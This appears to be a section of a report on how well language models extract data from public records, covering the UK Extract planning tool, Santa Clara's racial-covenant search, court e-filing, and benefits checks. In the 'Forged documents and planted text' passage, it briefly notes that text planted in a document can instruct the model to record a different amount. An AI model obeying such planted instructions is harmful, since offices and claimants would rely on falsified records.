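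A model can also invent a value when the text is readable. In one of Goh and Mueller's insurance claims, a shopkeeper phones to report that a customer slipped on a wet floor. He doesn't mention any insured object, so the correct entry is null. GPT-4.1 mini added an object of type "Other" with the identifier "OBJ-000001", which a format check would accept. The model probably added an identifier because records of this kind usually have one.

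Searching the document for "OBJ-000001" would reveal the problem, but the same kind of search can reject correct values. Another claim in the dataset, submitted on 16 August 2025, describes a crash that happened "yesterday". The correct incident date is 15 August, which appears nowhere in the text. A system that allows only copied values would have to leave the date field blank or send it to a person.

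### Formats, rules and broken files

Models sometimes find the right fact but record it in the wrong form. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared the model gpt-oss 20B with a person extracting data from ultrasound reports. The model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right. Some of its remaining errors were three-dimensional measurements that it did not fully split into separate fields. The person often made the same mistake, reading the measurement correctly but not entering it in three parts. This kind of error is therefore partly due to the form's design, and a clearer instruction might help both.

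*Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) has separate error categories for wrong units and for values that lose a qualifier, such as "~1.45 eV" recorded as "1.45 eV". The equivalent error in a property record would be to store "about 40 square metres" as exactly 40, which makes the area look more precise than it is in the document.

To extract other fields correctly, a model needs a definition of the field as well as the document. If the instructions don't specify whether "monthly rent" includes heating, two models can give different answers that are both defensible. Shen and colleagues found that some errors came from unclear field descriptions. After they clarified the schema, tightened the format instructions and added guidance for reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average F1 on images rose from 76.8 to 78.9. They made these changes together, so we can't tell how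 much the clearer descriptions contributed.

Broken output is the easiest error to notice because software rejects the file, as it did with the stray commas that Ferguson and colleagues counted. Automatic repair can make things worse if the model reached its output limit halfway through a list. Adding the missing brackets makes the file valid, so the missing rows go unnoticed.

### Is fabrication the main danger?

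In most counts of extraction errors, other mistakes are more common than hallucination, though the result depends on the model and the task.

*ConstructCIE* (2026) sorted the errors that models made when they extracted causes from reports of construction accidents. For the Qwen models, at most 3.7% of errors were hallucinations, while 43% to 53% came from extracting the wrong information. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model than most offices would use, hallucinations made up 87.4% of errors with one extraction strategy and 28.8% with another. The way an office sets up the task can therefore greatly change the kinds of error it gets, at least with a weak model.

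In ArticleMiner, omissions accounted for about 50% to 75% of the baseline systems' errors. On two other datasets, extra values were Claude Sonnet's most common error, at 57.0% and 59.9% of the total. On Tenckhoff and colleagues' emails, every setup also produced more wrong or extra values than missing ones, but their count does not separate invented values from those copied from the wrong place.

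Percentages like these can make a better system look worse when the total number of errors changes. With ordinary examples in the prompt, 75.5% of Sonnet's 2,697 errors on one ArticleMiner dataset were omissions. The study's proposed system raised that share to 92.1% but reduced total errors to 1,721, so omissions fell from about 2,040 to about 1,590.

The studies also define hallucination differently. Ferguson and colleagues use the word whenever a model fills a field that should be null. Under that rule, the "sex" from the seminar message is a hallucination, although the word is in the text. If hallucination means a value that appears nowhere in the document, "sex" is a wrong-instance error. The difference matters for checking output because a text search can catch "OBJ-000001" but not "sex".

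When capable models read legible documents, the evidence suggests that omissions and misplaced values are more common than invented text. An office that checks only for invented text would miss most of these errors. There is better evidence that invention is the main problem with small models and damaged scans. The usual test for invented text doesn't work where part of the page is unreadable, because there is no reliable text to search.

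### Random and repeated errors

The same form can produce different records on different runs, because the model gives each candidate token a probability and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Nearly all the probability is on the correct digit when a 7 is clearly printed, but if the 7 is smudged, the model might give 60% to 7 and 40% to 1. Tavares's rent would then come out as 742.50 in about six runs out of ten and as 142.50 in the rest.

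An office can often set the software to take the most likely token every time. This makes the answers more consistent, but it doesn't make an unclear digit easier to read. Small differences can still occur because servers process requests in groups, and the grouping can change how they round their calculations. Running a form several times can reveal an uncertain reading, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

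Errors that share a cause can do more harm than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose an office processes 10,000 rent claims and gets 200 rents wrong. If the errors are scattered, some rents will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel out in the office's budget. Now suppose all 200 come from one housing association, whose letters print the rent with heating included, and each is €60 too high. If the benefit covers the full rent, the office overpays €12,000 a month. The tenants may all have to pay it back, and next year's letters will cause the same error again.

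A random sample of 100 claims would contain about two errors in either case, so the office can't tell the two cases apart by the error rate alone. It has to check whether the errors share a sender, a form version or a field. The repeated error is easier to fix once someone finds it, because the office can correct the rule and look up all 200 claims, whereas it would have to find scattered errors one by one.

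### Who bears the errors?

Accuracy varies widely with language and handwriting. *CHURRO* (2025) tested systems on historical handwriting and scored how closely their output matched the correct text, with 100 as a perfect match. A combination of Microsoft's Azure OCR and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4 for Italian, 53.9 for English, 18.0 for Hebrew and 5.8 for Japanese. Even always choosing the best of the tested systems' outputs would have scored 93.1 for Italian but only 59.1 for Hebrew and 26.1 for Sanskrit. The pages also differ in age and condition, so language may not explain the whole gap.

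Names are especially prone to error. Models in that study often confused similar letters, such as "o" and "ø", frequently in proper names. Context can help a model restore a damaged common word, but it helps little with a surname. In the Uruguayan study, a program called Surya tended to read unclear Spanish text as English words. For the same reason, models may be more likely to misread names that are rare in their training data. A misspelled name can also stop the office from finding that person's other records.

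The problem is much greater for writing systems that models have rarely seen. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) found that, averaged over scripts, 12.5% of outputs were in the correct script, 68.4% were in a different one, and 6.0% were empty. Rare scripts count as much as the Latin alphabet in this average, so it is a poor guide to results in a typical European office. But it suggests that models tend to produce text even when they can't read the page. A clerk would notice text in the wrong alphabet much more easily than a wrong name in the right one.

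Training can close some of these gaps. In Bangladesh, land ownership is recorded in handwritten registers that are not allowed to leave government offices. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which six general models reached an F1 of at most 25.8%. The paper's own small model, trained on register pages, scored 95.0% on index pages and 96.8% on full records from villages that were not in its training data. The scoring methods differ, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is clearly large. This kind of training requires someone to collect and label pages, which is less likely to happen for a language with few documents in an office's files.

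These studies compare pages, not applicants, so they don't measure who loses money or has a claim delayed. But people with old deeds, handwritten forms or foreign certificates probably face more errors than those who submit clean digital files in a major language. An office could check this by measuring accuracy separately for each group of documents. An average over all files would hide the difference if most of them are easy to read.

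### Forged documents and planted text

A system can extract every value correctly and still record false information if the document itself has been falsified. In August 2026, a US appeals board found that a contractor may have used the chatbot Grok to alter financial statements in a dispute with the Department of Veterans Affairs over a terminated contract, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026). The board concluded that if the department had not noticed the changes, the department would have had to defend itself against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million.

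A system that copied those forged statements perfectly would have scored 100% on accuracy, because accuracy is measured against what the document states. To detect the forgery, someone has to compare the figures with another source, such as bank or tax records. Text planted in a document can also influence the model, for example by instructing it to record a different amount.

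## How has extraction worked on planning and property records?

Two public projects have published enough detail to trace extraction from the old file to the finished record. The UK government built Extract, a tool that turns old planning documents into digital maps and data for English councils. In California, Santa Clara County and a team of researchers searched millions of pages of property deeds for clauses that barred people from homes because of their race. Extract has to rebuild a whole record from every document, while the Californian system looks for one kind of clause, and this difference largely determines how much checking is left for staff.

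### From an old map to coordinates

Many of the planning restrictions that English councils enforce exist only on paper or as scans. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team inside the UK government, built a tool called Extract with the housing ministry. Extract handles conservation areas, which protect the character of historic neighbourhoods; Article 4 Directions, which withdraw the right to make certain changes to a property without planning permission; and tree preservation orders. In its *Extract evaluation* (2026), i.AI estimates that England has 190,000 to 240,000 of these documents, most of them tree preservation orders. Councils have published only 20% to 25% of them on the national planning data platform. Making one digital record by hand takes 15 minutes to two hours.

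The text is the easier part. A language model reads it and fills in a fixed schema, using structured output. The map is harder, because the record must state exactly which land the restriction covers. According to MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2025), a post by the housing ministry's digital team, and Google's *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions*, the system combines Google's Gemini model with ordinary mapping and image software. It works in four steps:

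1. It finds the map in the document and saves it as an image.
2. It places the map. Gemini reads road names, addresses and landmarks to work out where the area is. The software then looks for points that appear on both the old map and a modern one, such as road junctions and corners of buildings, and uses them to stretch and rotate the old map into position.
3. It traces the restricted area or the trees. Gemini identifies what to trace, for example a red boundary around a row of terraced houses, and tools such as Meta's Segment Anything follow the outline.
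4. It converts the traced shapes into geographic coordinates, using the position from step 2.

This produces a draft in about two minutes. A council officer then compares the draft with the original, corrects it and exports it. In *Extract* (2026), a post from April, MHCLG Digital requires officers to confirm that the data is accurate before anyone relies on it.

Officers care most about the second step. In late 2025, the project team tested two prototypes with eight users from seven authorities, according to Digital Land's weekly note *Meetings and partings*. Users valued the automatic placing of the map, which is the slowest part of the job by hand. But few were satisfied with the traced shapes, and many redrew them. The team has since improved the tool, so these findings are better evidence of which parts are hard than of how well the released version works.

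### How good are the drafts?

i.AI opened Extract to all English councils on 4 June 2026, as it records in *Building better planning*. For the evaluation, it had run the tool on 413 documents that already had digital records and compared the drafts with those records. It counted the draft of an area as good if it overlapped the existing shape by at least 80%, where overlap means

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both shapes}}{\text{area inside either shape}}$$

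Suppose the true area is a square 450 metres wide, and the draft shows the same square 50 metres too far east. The two squares share a strip 400 metres wide and together cover one 500 metres wide, so the overlap is 80% and the draft passes. But several houses along the east and west edges would have the wrong planning status.

Tree preservation orders had a different test. At least 80% of the trees and zones had to be close to the right place, meaning within 10 metres for a single tree and with at least 30% overlap for a group or a wood. A tree plotted 10 metres out may appear in the neighbour's garden. i.AI defines a "good" draft as one that needs only minor edits, so an officer still has to make those edits.

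| Document type | Documents tested | What the draft had to get right | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 211 | Area, with 80% overlap | 81–89% |
| Article 4 Directions | 80 | Area, with 80% overlap | 40–58% |
| | | 80% of the development rights affected | 69–88% |
| Tree preservation orders | 122 | 80% of trees and zones close to the right place | 58–72% |
| | | Every tree and zone listed | 90–97% |

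The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. i.AI expects 59% to 72% of drafts across all documents in England to need only minor edits, and concludes that Extract is "not suitable to be an automated solution". The overall figure is close to the figure for tree preservation orders because these orders make up nearly nine in ten of the documents. They also have the most lenient test for position.

Extract did best on conservation areas, partly because the test documents were mostly recent appraisals, whose maps resemble modern ones. Article 4 Directions are often older and can cover open land with few landmarks. Councils have already published 86% to 88% of their conservation areas, so Extract performs best on the type of record with the least left to extract.

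The software almost always found the map, but sometimes could not place it because there were too few clues to its location. One map from Stoke-on-Trent had the heading "Oakhill bowling club" and a circle marked T1, but no road names, addresses or council name. Tracing shapes failed on crowded maps, such as one of the Regent's Canal in London that shows two conservation areas and several categories of building. Because the software places the map and traces the shapes independently, an officer can often keep the result of one step when the other has failed.

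An academic test found the same weak point. In *Plan2Map*, Degen and Deb (2026) ran their own system on 208 UK planning records, and 67.8% of its boundaries reached 80% overlap. The median overlap was 90%, but some very poor boundaries pulled the mean down to 74%. Most of the remaining errors came from locating and aligning the map. The *Plan2Map Project Page* (Degen, Deb and colleagues, 2026) presents the task through Article 4 Directions, the type on which Extract did worst. The two systems were tested on different documents, so the scores don't show which is better.

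Extract's prototype had also appeared more accurate in 2025. MHCLG Digital reported that 90% of traced boundaries matched the hand-drawn shape and 82% had centres close to the right place. The later test is harder because each draft must have both the right shape and the right position. If the two kinds of error were independent, only about 74% of the prototype's drafts would have met both requirements. The team had also kept the prototype's test set small so that it could repeat the test quickly.

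### Dates in Extract and in manual records

Extract handled text much better than maps. i.AI checked two dates for each tree preservation order, when the council made it and when the council later confirmed it. The shares in the table are out of all the orders tested, including those whose documents don't contain the date.

| | Made date, by hand | Made date, Extract | Confirmed date, by hand | Confirmed date, Extract |
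|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in document, record correct | 66% | 93% | 59% | 74% |
| Date in document, record wrong | 1% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Date in document, record blank | 27% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| No date in document, record wrong | – | 2% | – | 1% |
| No date in document, record blank | – | 1% | – | 25% |

For the made date, i.AI could not judge a further 3% of documents, or the manual records where the document had no date.

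Blank fields account for almost all of the gap between 93% and 66%. Staff entered the wrong made date in only 1% of cases but left the field empty in 27%, although the document stated the date. Some staff may not have needed the field, so the comparison is better evidence that software fills in fields that busy staff skip than that people misread dates. Staff entered the wrong confirmed date more often, in 7% of records.

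Extract got practically all made and confirmed dates right where the date was present and i.AI could judge it. Its 74% on confirmed dates is lower than its 93% on made dates, but about a quarter of the documents contain no confirmed date.

When a document did not give the date the order was made, Extract more often took another date from the page than left the field blank. This produced only two or three wrong dates across 122 orders, too few to give a reliable rate. i.AI saw no invented dates, so these were wrong-instance errors. An officer would need to read the sentence around the date to notice them.

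### Three runs on the same documents

i.AI also ran the whole test set three times to see whether the drafts stayed the same.

| Extract's draft was good | Conservation areas | Article 4 Directions | Tree preservation orders | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 79% | 39% | 56% | 64% |
| Sometimes | 10% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| Never | 12% | 42% | 26% | 22% |

In the text of its evaluation, i.AI says that around one in five documents gave good results only some of the time, but its table gives 14%. It doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the mix of documents. Conservation area documents gave the most consistent results. They make up half of the test set but only about 6% of the documents in England. Weighting the three document types by i.AI's national estimates gives about 56% good every time, 18% sometimes and 26% never. A council with a typical backlog should expect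 results closer to these figures than to those in the table's last column.

Running a document again can produce a good draft after a bad one, but about six in ten of the test documents that gave at least one poor draft never gave a good one. Repeated runs can't supply information that is missing from the document, such as road names on a map that doesn't show them.

### Gaps in the ground truth

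i.AI checked Extract's boundaries against the council's existing records, which it treated as correct. But i.AI itself calls the manual process prone to error, so some mismatches may be errors in the council's records. One aim of the evaluation was to compare Extract with human performance, but the published results do this only for dates. A similar comparison for maps would require two officers to draw the same boundary separately, to show how often people reach 80% overlap with each other.

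Some records had no usable answer for other fields. On the national platform, 16% of records had no name and 26% had no start date. The records that i.AI collected often left out the development rights that an Article 4 Direction affects, so i.AI had fewer examples for scoring that field and has less confidence in the score. i.AI published no overall accuracy for free text, although it judged Extract very good at transcribing it, including handwriting.

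In a few cases, Extract listed trees that were missing from the council's record. The original order covered these trees, but someone had since felled them or the council had removed part of the order. Extract had read the document correctly, but the council's record included the later changes. An office that digitises old files therefore has to decide whether a field should hold what the document states or what is still in force. Reading the original document more accurately won't show what is still in force, because the later change is in another file.

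The test also used only documents that councils had already digitised, whereas the tool is mainly for documents they have not yet digitised. i.AI assumes the two groups are similar. For tree preservation orders, i.AI drew the sample from councils that had published theirs on the platform, which holds only 16% to 20% of these orders. Extract will do worse on the backlog than in the test if councils started with clear, recent maps and left the faded ones for later, but it may do about as well if they started with the most important orders.

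### The estimate of time saved

i.AI estimates that Extract will cut the total time for making these records by 40% to 55%. For a council with around 600 documents, that means about 260 hours of work where manual methods would take 515.

The estimate depends mostly on the share of good drafts, about 65%, and the time that a good draft saves. In test sessions, users took 5 to 20 minutes to review and correct a good draft, and i.AI used 75% as the most likely saving. It assumed that poor drafts save no time, because it had no data on how long users need to repair them. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.75 gives 49%, near the middle of the published range.

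The assumption about poor drafts is probably too cautious, since officers can often reuse part of the work. The other inputs could be too high or too low. They come from a small number of users in test sessions, and i.AI says it has low confidence in the estimates. The government's June 2026 press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, omits that warning and says Extract is expected to save the average council around 255 hours.

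By 17 June, 50 planning authorities were using Extract and had processed over 1,000 documents, according to MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026). These figures measure use, not accuracy. The same post quotes a Stoke-on-Trent official who found the extracted data "100% accurate" on a small sample. The Oakhill map that Extract could not place came from the same city.

Mistakes that officers miss can affect people who never use Extract, because the records go to a national platform that applicants and software companies consult. Digital Land's *A note on the technology* says the tool is exempt from the government's algorithmic transparency record because it doesn't assist a decision with public effect. The team planned to add an entry anyway, which seems sensible because MHCLG Digital expects the checked data to inform planning decisions.

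### Searching deeds for one clause

In the first half of the 20th century, many US property deeds included racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying, renting or occupying a home. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, and the Fair Housing Act made them illegal in 1968, but the clauses remain in the records. A 2021 California law requires every county to find and redact them, and to keep an unredacted copy.

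Santa Clara County has 84 million pages of property records. In late 2022, two employees read 89,000 of them and found about 400 covenants. At one page a minute, one person reading day and night would need about 160 years to read the rest. Los Angeles County hired a private firm to do the same task for $8 million over seven years.

In *AI for scaling legal reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built with the county. They processed 7.2 million pages from before 1980 and concentrated on those from 1902 onwards, because earlier deeds are handwritten and no OCR software they tried could read them well.

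After OCR, a language model checks each page for a racial covenant and copies out any it finds. Since models don't always copy exactly, a conventional program finds the most similar passage in the OCR text and draws a box around it on the scan, so that a reviewer can quickly see what the model found.

The researchers made the model by further training (fine-tuning) Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of this one task. They had 3,801 labelled pages from Santa Clara and from counties in Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. To get enough examples of a rare clause, they first picked pages containing words such as "Mongolian" or "Asiatic". They later added pages that earlier versions of the model had flagged, rightly or wrongly, and a sample of pages that those versions had not flagged. Of the labelled pages, 79% contained a covenant. The researchers used about four fifths of the labelled pages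 for training and kept the other 739 for testing.

### Keyword search and general models

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keyword search that tolerates misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, instructions only | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% | 99.4% |

A keyword search for "white" finds many covenants, but far more surnames and street names. An exact search also misses words that the OCR software misread on poor scans, such as "Caucian" or "Causasan" for "Caucasian". Fine-tuning helped the model handle such errors. An earlier version of the study, the preprint *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) by Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, compares two OCR programs. Tesseract visibly garbled old deeds, but the model still reached an F1 of 0.986 on its text, compared with 0.997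 on the better program's text.

The comparison with general models dates from mid-2024. Surani and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the accuracy test because it would have been too expensive at this scale, and much better models have appeared since. The table therefore shows that a small trained model beat a cheap general model from that time. A county can't tell from this result whether it would still need to train its own model.

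Precision is also much higher in this test than it would be in the archive, because more than seven in ten test pages contain a covenant, compared with fewer than two in a thousand pages in the full collection. The misspelling-tolerant search, for instance, had 99.2% precision in the test and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean pages. At the same rate, it would flag about 158,000 clean pages in the archive, where the final system found roughly 8,600 deeds with covenants. Fewer than one hit in 20 would be real.

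The clean test pages were probably harder than average, because many were included only because a keyword or an earlier model had flagged them. The real number of false hits might therefore be much lower. Still, Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told StateScoop that even a 2.2% rate would have added large review costs, so the team dropped this method.

The fine-tuned model flagged no clean pages in the test, but the published rates imply that the test had only about 180 of them. With so few pages, the true rate of wrongly flagged clean pages could still be as high as 1.7%, or around 120,000 pages in the archive. Only a check on the archive itself could determine the actual rate there.

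### False hits in the archive

When Surani and colleagues checked hits from the full collection, they found a kind of error that had not appeared in the test. Some deeds from the 1970s contain "fair housing" clauses, which forbid owners to discriminate by race. The model flagged several of these as racial covenants, especially on poor scans. All the Santa Clara pages in the test were from before the 1940s, so the model had never processed a clause that mentions race in order to ban discrimination.

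The model's confidence scores helped to remove these errors. The score compares how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" as its answer:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{e^{w_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{w_{\text{yes}}} + e^{w_{\text{no}}}}$$

Here $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the numbers the model calculates for the two words before it picks one. More than 90% of the false hits from the later decades scored below 75%, while no known covenant scored that low, so the researchers discarded everything below 75%. They also discarded any passage containing "fair housing".

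They then checked a random sample of 200 of the remaining hits and found two false ones. Precision in the archive is therefore between 96.4% and 99.7%, with 95% confidence. This is stronger evidence than the perfect test score because the sample comes from the pages the county has to process.

The remaining false hits take time to review but should not lead to wrong redactions. Staff at the recorder's office look at each highlighted passage and send it to the county's lawyers, who can approve the redaction, ask for corrections or reject it. State law requires this legal review for every redaction. By the time of the article, lawyers had confirmed more than 5,200 of the covenants.

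### Covenants that the search missed

Nobody reviews the pages that the model passes over, and the test is a poor measure of how many covenants they contain. A recall of 99.4% means the model missed three or four of the roughly 560 covenants in the test set. But most of the covenants in the set were there because a keyword search or an earlier version of the model had found them. The set was unlikely to include deeds that express the restriction in unusual words, or scans so bad that no racial term survives OCR. Recall in the archive is therefore probably lower than 99.4%, by an amount that can't be estimated from the test.

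Checking directly how many covenants the model missed would take a lot of reading, because missed covenants would be so rare. If the model found only 90% of the covenants, it would have missed about 950 deeds, or one in every 7,500 pages. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, someone would have to read about 22,600 randomly chosen pages, which would take around 375 hours at a page a minute. Anyone could check more quickly by running the model on the 89,000 pages that county staff read in 2022 and comparing the results. People miss covenants too, and Surani and colleagues mention some that the system found after manual reviewers had overlooked them.

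The number of missed deeds can also understate the number of homes missed, because some covenants cover a whole neighbourhood. One in Palo Alto applied to 196 homes. In the preprint, 412 of these documents accounted for 18,871 plots of land.

The researchers searched only for covenants that explicitly mention race. This left out clauses like one from Detroit, cited in the preprint, against buyers who "would be injurious to the locality", which a court read as excluding African Americans. It also left out restrictions based on religion, family status and other characteristics, which the Californian law also covers.

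### Finding the property on a map

The county also wanted to locate the properties, which required extracting fields from each deed. Old deeds rarely give a modern address. A typical one instead refers to a map recorded on 6 June 1896 "in Book 'I' of Maps at page 25".

GPT-4o mini extracted the map name, book and page from the OCR text. A program then looked for the closest match in the county surveyor's list of maps and used the correct book and page given there to find the location. For common maps that were missing from the digital system, the researchers searched the surveyor's scans by hand. These steps located 81.9% of the properties to within a few blocks.

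The surveyor's list makes errors easier to catch, because a misread map name or page number will often match nothing on it. The researchers checked 50 locations by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of up to 6%.

### What the search cost

Running the fine-tuned model on all 7.2 million pages took 7.25 days and cost $356. The researchers estimate that the same job would cost $18,768 with GPT-3.5 and $1.9 million with a person paid the state's minimum wage. The published figures vary because the project grew. The preprint covers 5.2 million pages at a cost of $258, and parts of the journal article still repeat the preprint's estimates of $1.4 million and about 86,500 hours for manual review. Manually reviewing 7.2 million pages at a page a minute would take 120,000 hours.

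The $356 appears to cover only the computer time for the language model. OCR alone took 294 hours (about 12 days) on four processors, longer than the 7.25 days given for the whole run. Labelling thousands of pages, building the software and reviewing the hits took far more staff time. Another county could avoid much of that work because Stanford RegLab offers the trained model free of charge, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Surani and colleagues report that the model works well in other counties without further training, but they give no accuracy figures for those places. In the preprint, they advise each new user to test it on local deeds first.

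### Checking a clause and checking a record

A covenant is much easier to verify than a planning record. The reviewer in Santa Clara reads one highlighted passage and decides whether it restricts people by race. An officer using Extract has to check the position of the map, the outline, the dates and perhaps several hundred trees, and any of them can be wrong while the rest are right. Users spent 5 to 20 minutes on even a good draft. At ten minutes each, reviewing 200,000 documents would take about 33,000 hours, while reviewing Santa Clara's 8,600 hits would take about 1,400.

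An officer using Extract has the whole document open and can catch an omission, such as tree T7 missing from the draft, though a busy reviewer may not notice it. In Santa Clara, reviewers don't look at the pages where the model found no covenant. This saves the county a lot of time, but it also means the county can't discover the covenants the model missed.

The county can accept that risk more easily than a planning office could. If a covenant is missed, the deed stays as it was, with a clause that no court will enforce, and the owner can still ask for its removal. But a tree missing from a digital preservation order is a new error, and a homeowner who checks the national platform will find no restriction and may cut the tree down.

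## How has extraction worked in courts, benefits offices and other public bodies?

Courts and benefits offices have published much less about their errors than the UK team behind Extract has. They mostly report the number of documents processed or hours saved. The highest accuracy figures come from court software, some of it older than today's language models, and the lowest come from US inspectors who checked automated veterans' claims.

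### Comparing a court filing with its form

A lawyer who files a document electronically types details such as the case number into an online form and attaches the document as a PDF. Someone then has to check that the two agree before the court accepts the filing. In Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a set of slides for the Texas Judicial Council, the company behind the state's e-filing system divides this work among five programs:

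1. The first takes a new filing from the queue and locks it for automated review.
2. The second downloads the PDF and identifies the type of document.
3. The third compares what the filer typed with what the document states, to determine what to do with the filing.
4. The fourth updates the filing and accepts, returns or rejects it.
5. The fifth enters the details in the clerk's own case management system.

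Suppose a lawyer types case number 24-0187 and the software reads 24-0178 in the PDF. The mismatch shows an error, but not whether the lawyer mistyped the number or the software misread it. If the two numbers match, the number is very likely right, because a typing slip and a misreading rarely produce the same wrong number. The office that processes Tavares's paper form has no typed copy to compare. The method also doesn't help with facts the filer never typed, or with a mistake the filer made in both the typed entry and the PDF.

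*Improving document processing with automation*, by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a US nonprofit that advises courts, reports that the software was right about 60% of the time when a Texas court first used it, on a single case type. Staff reviewed the software's decisions and gave feedback, and each clerk's office supplied its own data to train the model. Accuracy eventually rose to almost 95%, which NCSC calls "better than human performance". But NCSC gives no sample size and no accuracy figure for the clerks. It also doesn't define a correct result, which could be a single field, a whole filing or the decision to accept the filing.

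Tyler's slides give more detail on volume. They cover April 2023 to April 2024 in Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth.

| | County courts at law | Probate courts |
|---|---|---|
| All filings | 93,593 | 78,064 |
| Filings the software handled | 18,358 | 12,755 |
| Of these, returned to the filer | 220 (1.2%) | 228 (1.8%) |

Sending a faulty filing back is often the correct decision, so the return rates aren't error rates. If NCSC's 95% applied to whole filings in the county courts, about 920 of the 18,358 would contain a mistake. Even if all 220 returns were mistakes, the software would have accepted another 700 or so filings with something wrong in them. Neither NCSC nor Tyler Technologies counts the errors in accepted filings. The software also handled no more than a fifth of the total, and if those were the simplest filings, comparing its accuracy with that of clerks who handle the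 rest would be unfair to the clerks.

Palm Beach County in Florida reported an even higher figure. According to the consultant Allyson Brunette, in *Humanizing Justice*, the county tried similar software on a few document types in 2018, after training it on hundreds of documents. Staff audited every document the software had organised and found it 98% to 99% accurate. A full audit is stronger evidence than NCSC offers, though the result applies only to the few types in the pilot. Brunette adds that the software far outperformed people, but again there is no human error rate or supporting study. According to Tyler's slides, over 40% of the county's filings were processed "hands off", so staff probably still handled more than half of them at some stage.

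The Palm Beach pilot took place four years before ChatGPT came out. In describing the Texas software, NCSC and Tyler mention AI and robotic process automation (software that carries out a clerk's routine steps on a computer), but not a language model. These results are therefore evidence that trained software can work well on familiar court documents, but they are weak evidence of how a general language model would handle the same files.

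To find out whether the software does better than clerks, a court would need to give both the same filings and have someone else check the results. i.AI's check of the dates in Extract and in council records came closer to such a test.

### Checking uploads in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania uses AI earlier, while applicants are still uploading documents. The state was under pressure to make fewer mistakes in SNAP, the US food aid programme, because a 2025 federal law, H.R. 1, makes states with high payment error rates pay part of the cost of benefits. Nava PBC, which builds software for governments, had six weeks to help set up a tool for catching bad uploads.

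Nava later developed it into an open-source service called Document AI. According to the notes for Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch*, a podcast episode from October 2026 that Nava sponsored, the service checks whether an upload is legible and of the right type, then extracts key fields for a caseworker to review. It runs on Amazon's AI services, including the OCR program Textract, and uses document schemas written in plain language. Applicants can opt out or submit a document despite a warning. Nava deliberately left eligibility rules out of the software, so the caseworker still decides the claim.

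Pennsylvania began piloting the tool with some applicants in October 2025 and launched it that December, according to Times Observer's *State unveils system to reduce SNAP error rates* (2025). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Launches New Tools to Improve Customer Experience* reports that the tool scanned about 12,000 documents in the pilot and flagged 25% of them. Officials credit it with cutting illegible or incorrect documents by 80% and saving more than 700 hours of staff time. That is about 14 minutes for each of the roughly 3,000 flagged documents, which is plausible if staff would otherwise have had to contact the applicant.

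Sending doubtful documents straight back to the applicant makes sense. If a photo of a payslip is blurred, no later check can recover the missing digits, but the applicant can take another photo. A caseworker might not notice the problem for weeks.

The state's announcement includes neither the share of flagged documents that were actually fine nor the share of unreadable ones that passed, so readers can't judge how well the screening works. False alarms matter because an applicant warned about a good document may give up or spend an evening looking for another. The announcement also includes no accuracy figure for extracted fields. It describes only the screening for blur, image quality and relevance, so the pilot may not have tested extraction at all.

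Pennsylvania's payment error rate fell from 16.6% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2025, according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *Pennsylvania SNAP error rate falls*. But the tool can account for little or none of this drop, since the pilot started only in October 2025 and covered just some applicants. From 2026, its effect will be hard to isolate because the state launched other tools at the same time. One gets income data directly from employers, and another searches case records for missing signatures and miscalculated wages.

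A pilot in Maryland may provide better evidence. In September 2026, Nava was testing Document AI with 10% of the people who use the state's online benefits application and aimed to reach the whole state by December, according to Nava PBC's *Nava Labs Demo Day* (2026). If the state chose the 10% at random, it could compare their claims with everyone else's during the pilot.

Other agencies also report how much work AI saves but not how accurate it is. Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, found that using AI to check documents reduced manual tasks by 40% in its pilots, according to Route Fifty's *California's health insurance marketplace further expands AI for document verification* (2026). Without an error rate, this figure doesn't show that the system is reliable, because a system that accepted every document unread would save even more work.

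### Grant applications in Portugal

The most detailed figures for a benefits system come from Portugal. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes two systems that Marques, Duarte and colleagues built with GPT-4o. One, ReClaim, checks households' claims for reimbursement of energy-saving improvements such as new windows and solar panels. Households submitted about 80,000 applications, with an average of 11 documents each.

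ReClaim works much like the Texas software. GPT-4o reads the invoices and certificates and fills in a fixed list of fields, and the system compares these with what the applicant entered on the form. If the buyer's name on the invoice matches the applicant's, the reviewer sees "No Verification Needed". If the form and the invoice give different amounts, such as €1,254 and €1,323, the label is "Manual Check". About 10% of the documents were in file formats the system couldn't handle, and it flagged them for reviewers to check. Processing cost about €0.09 per application, or roughly €7,200 for all 80,000.

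Marques and colleagues evaluated about 7,000 of these checks from 200 applications and found 88% of them accurate. Most of the errors were minor, such as misspellings and false alarms, which a reviewer could recognise immediately. They report that reviewers could skip manual validation for about 76% of checks, including some with mistakes obvious enough not to need investigation.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If reviewers can skip every accurate check as well as the obviously wrong ones, they should be able to skip at least 88%. A correctly detected discrepancy may count as accurate but still need a person to resolve it, or the 76% may be an average over sections of the application, which contain different numbers of fields. The lower figure is safer for planning staff time.

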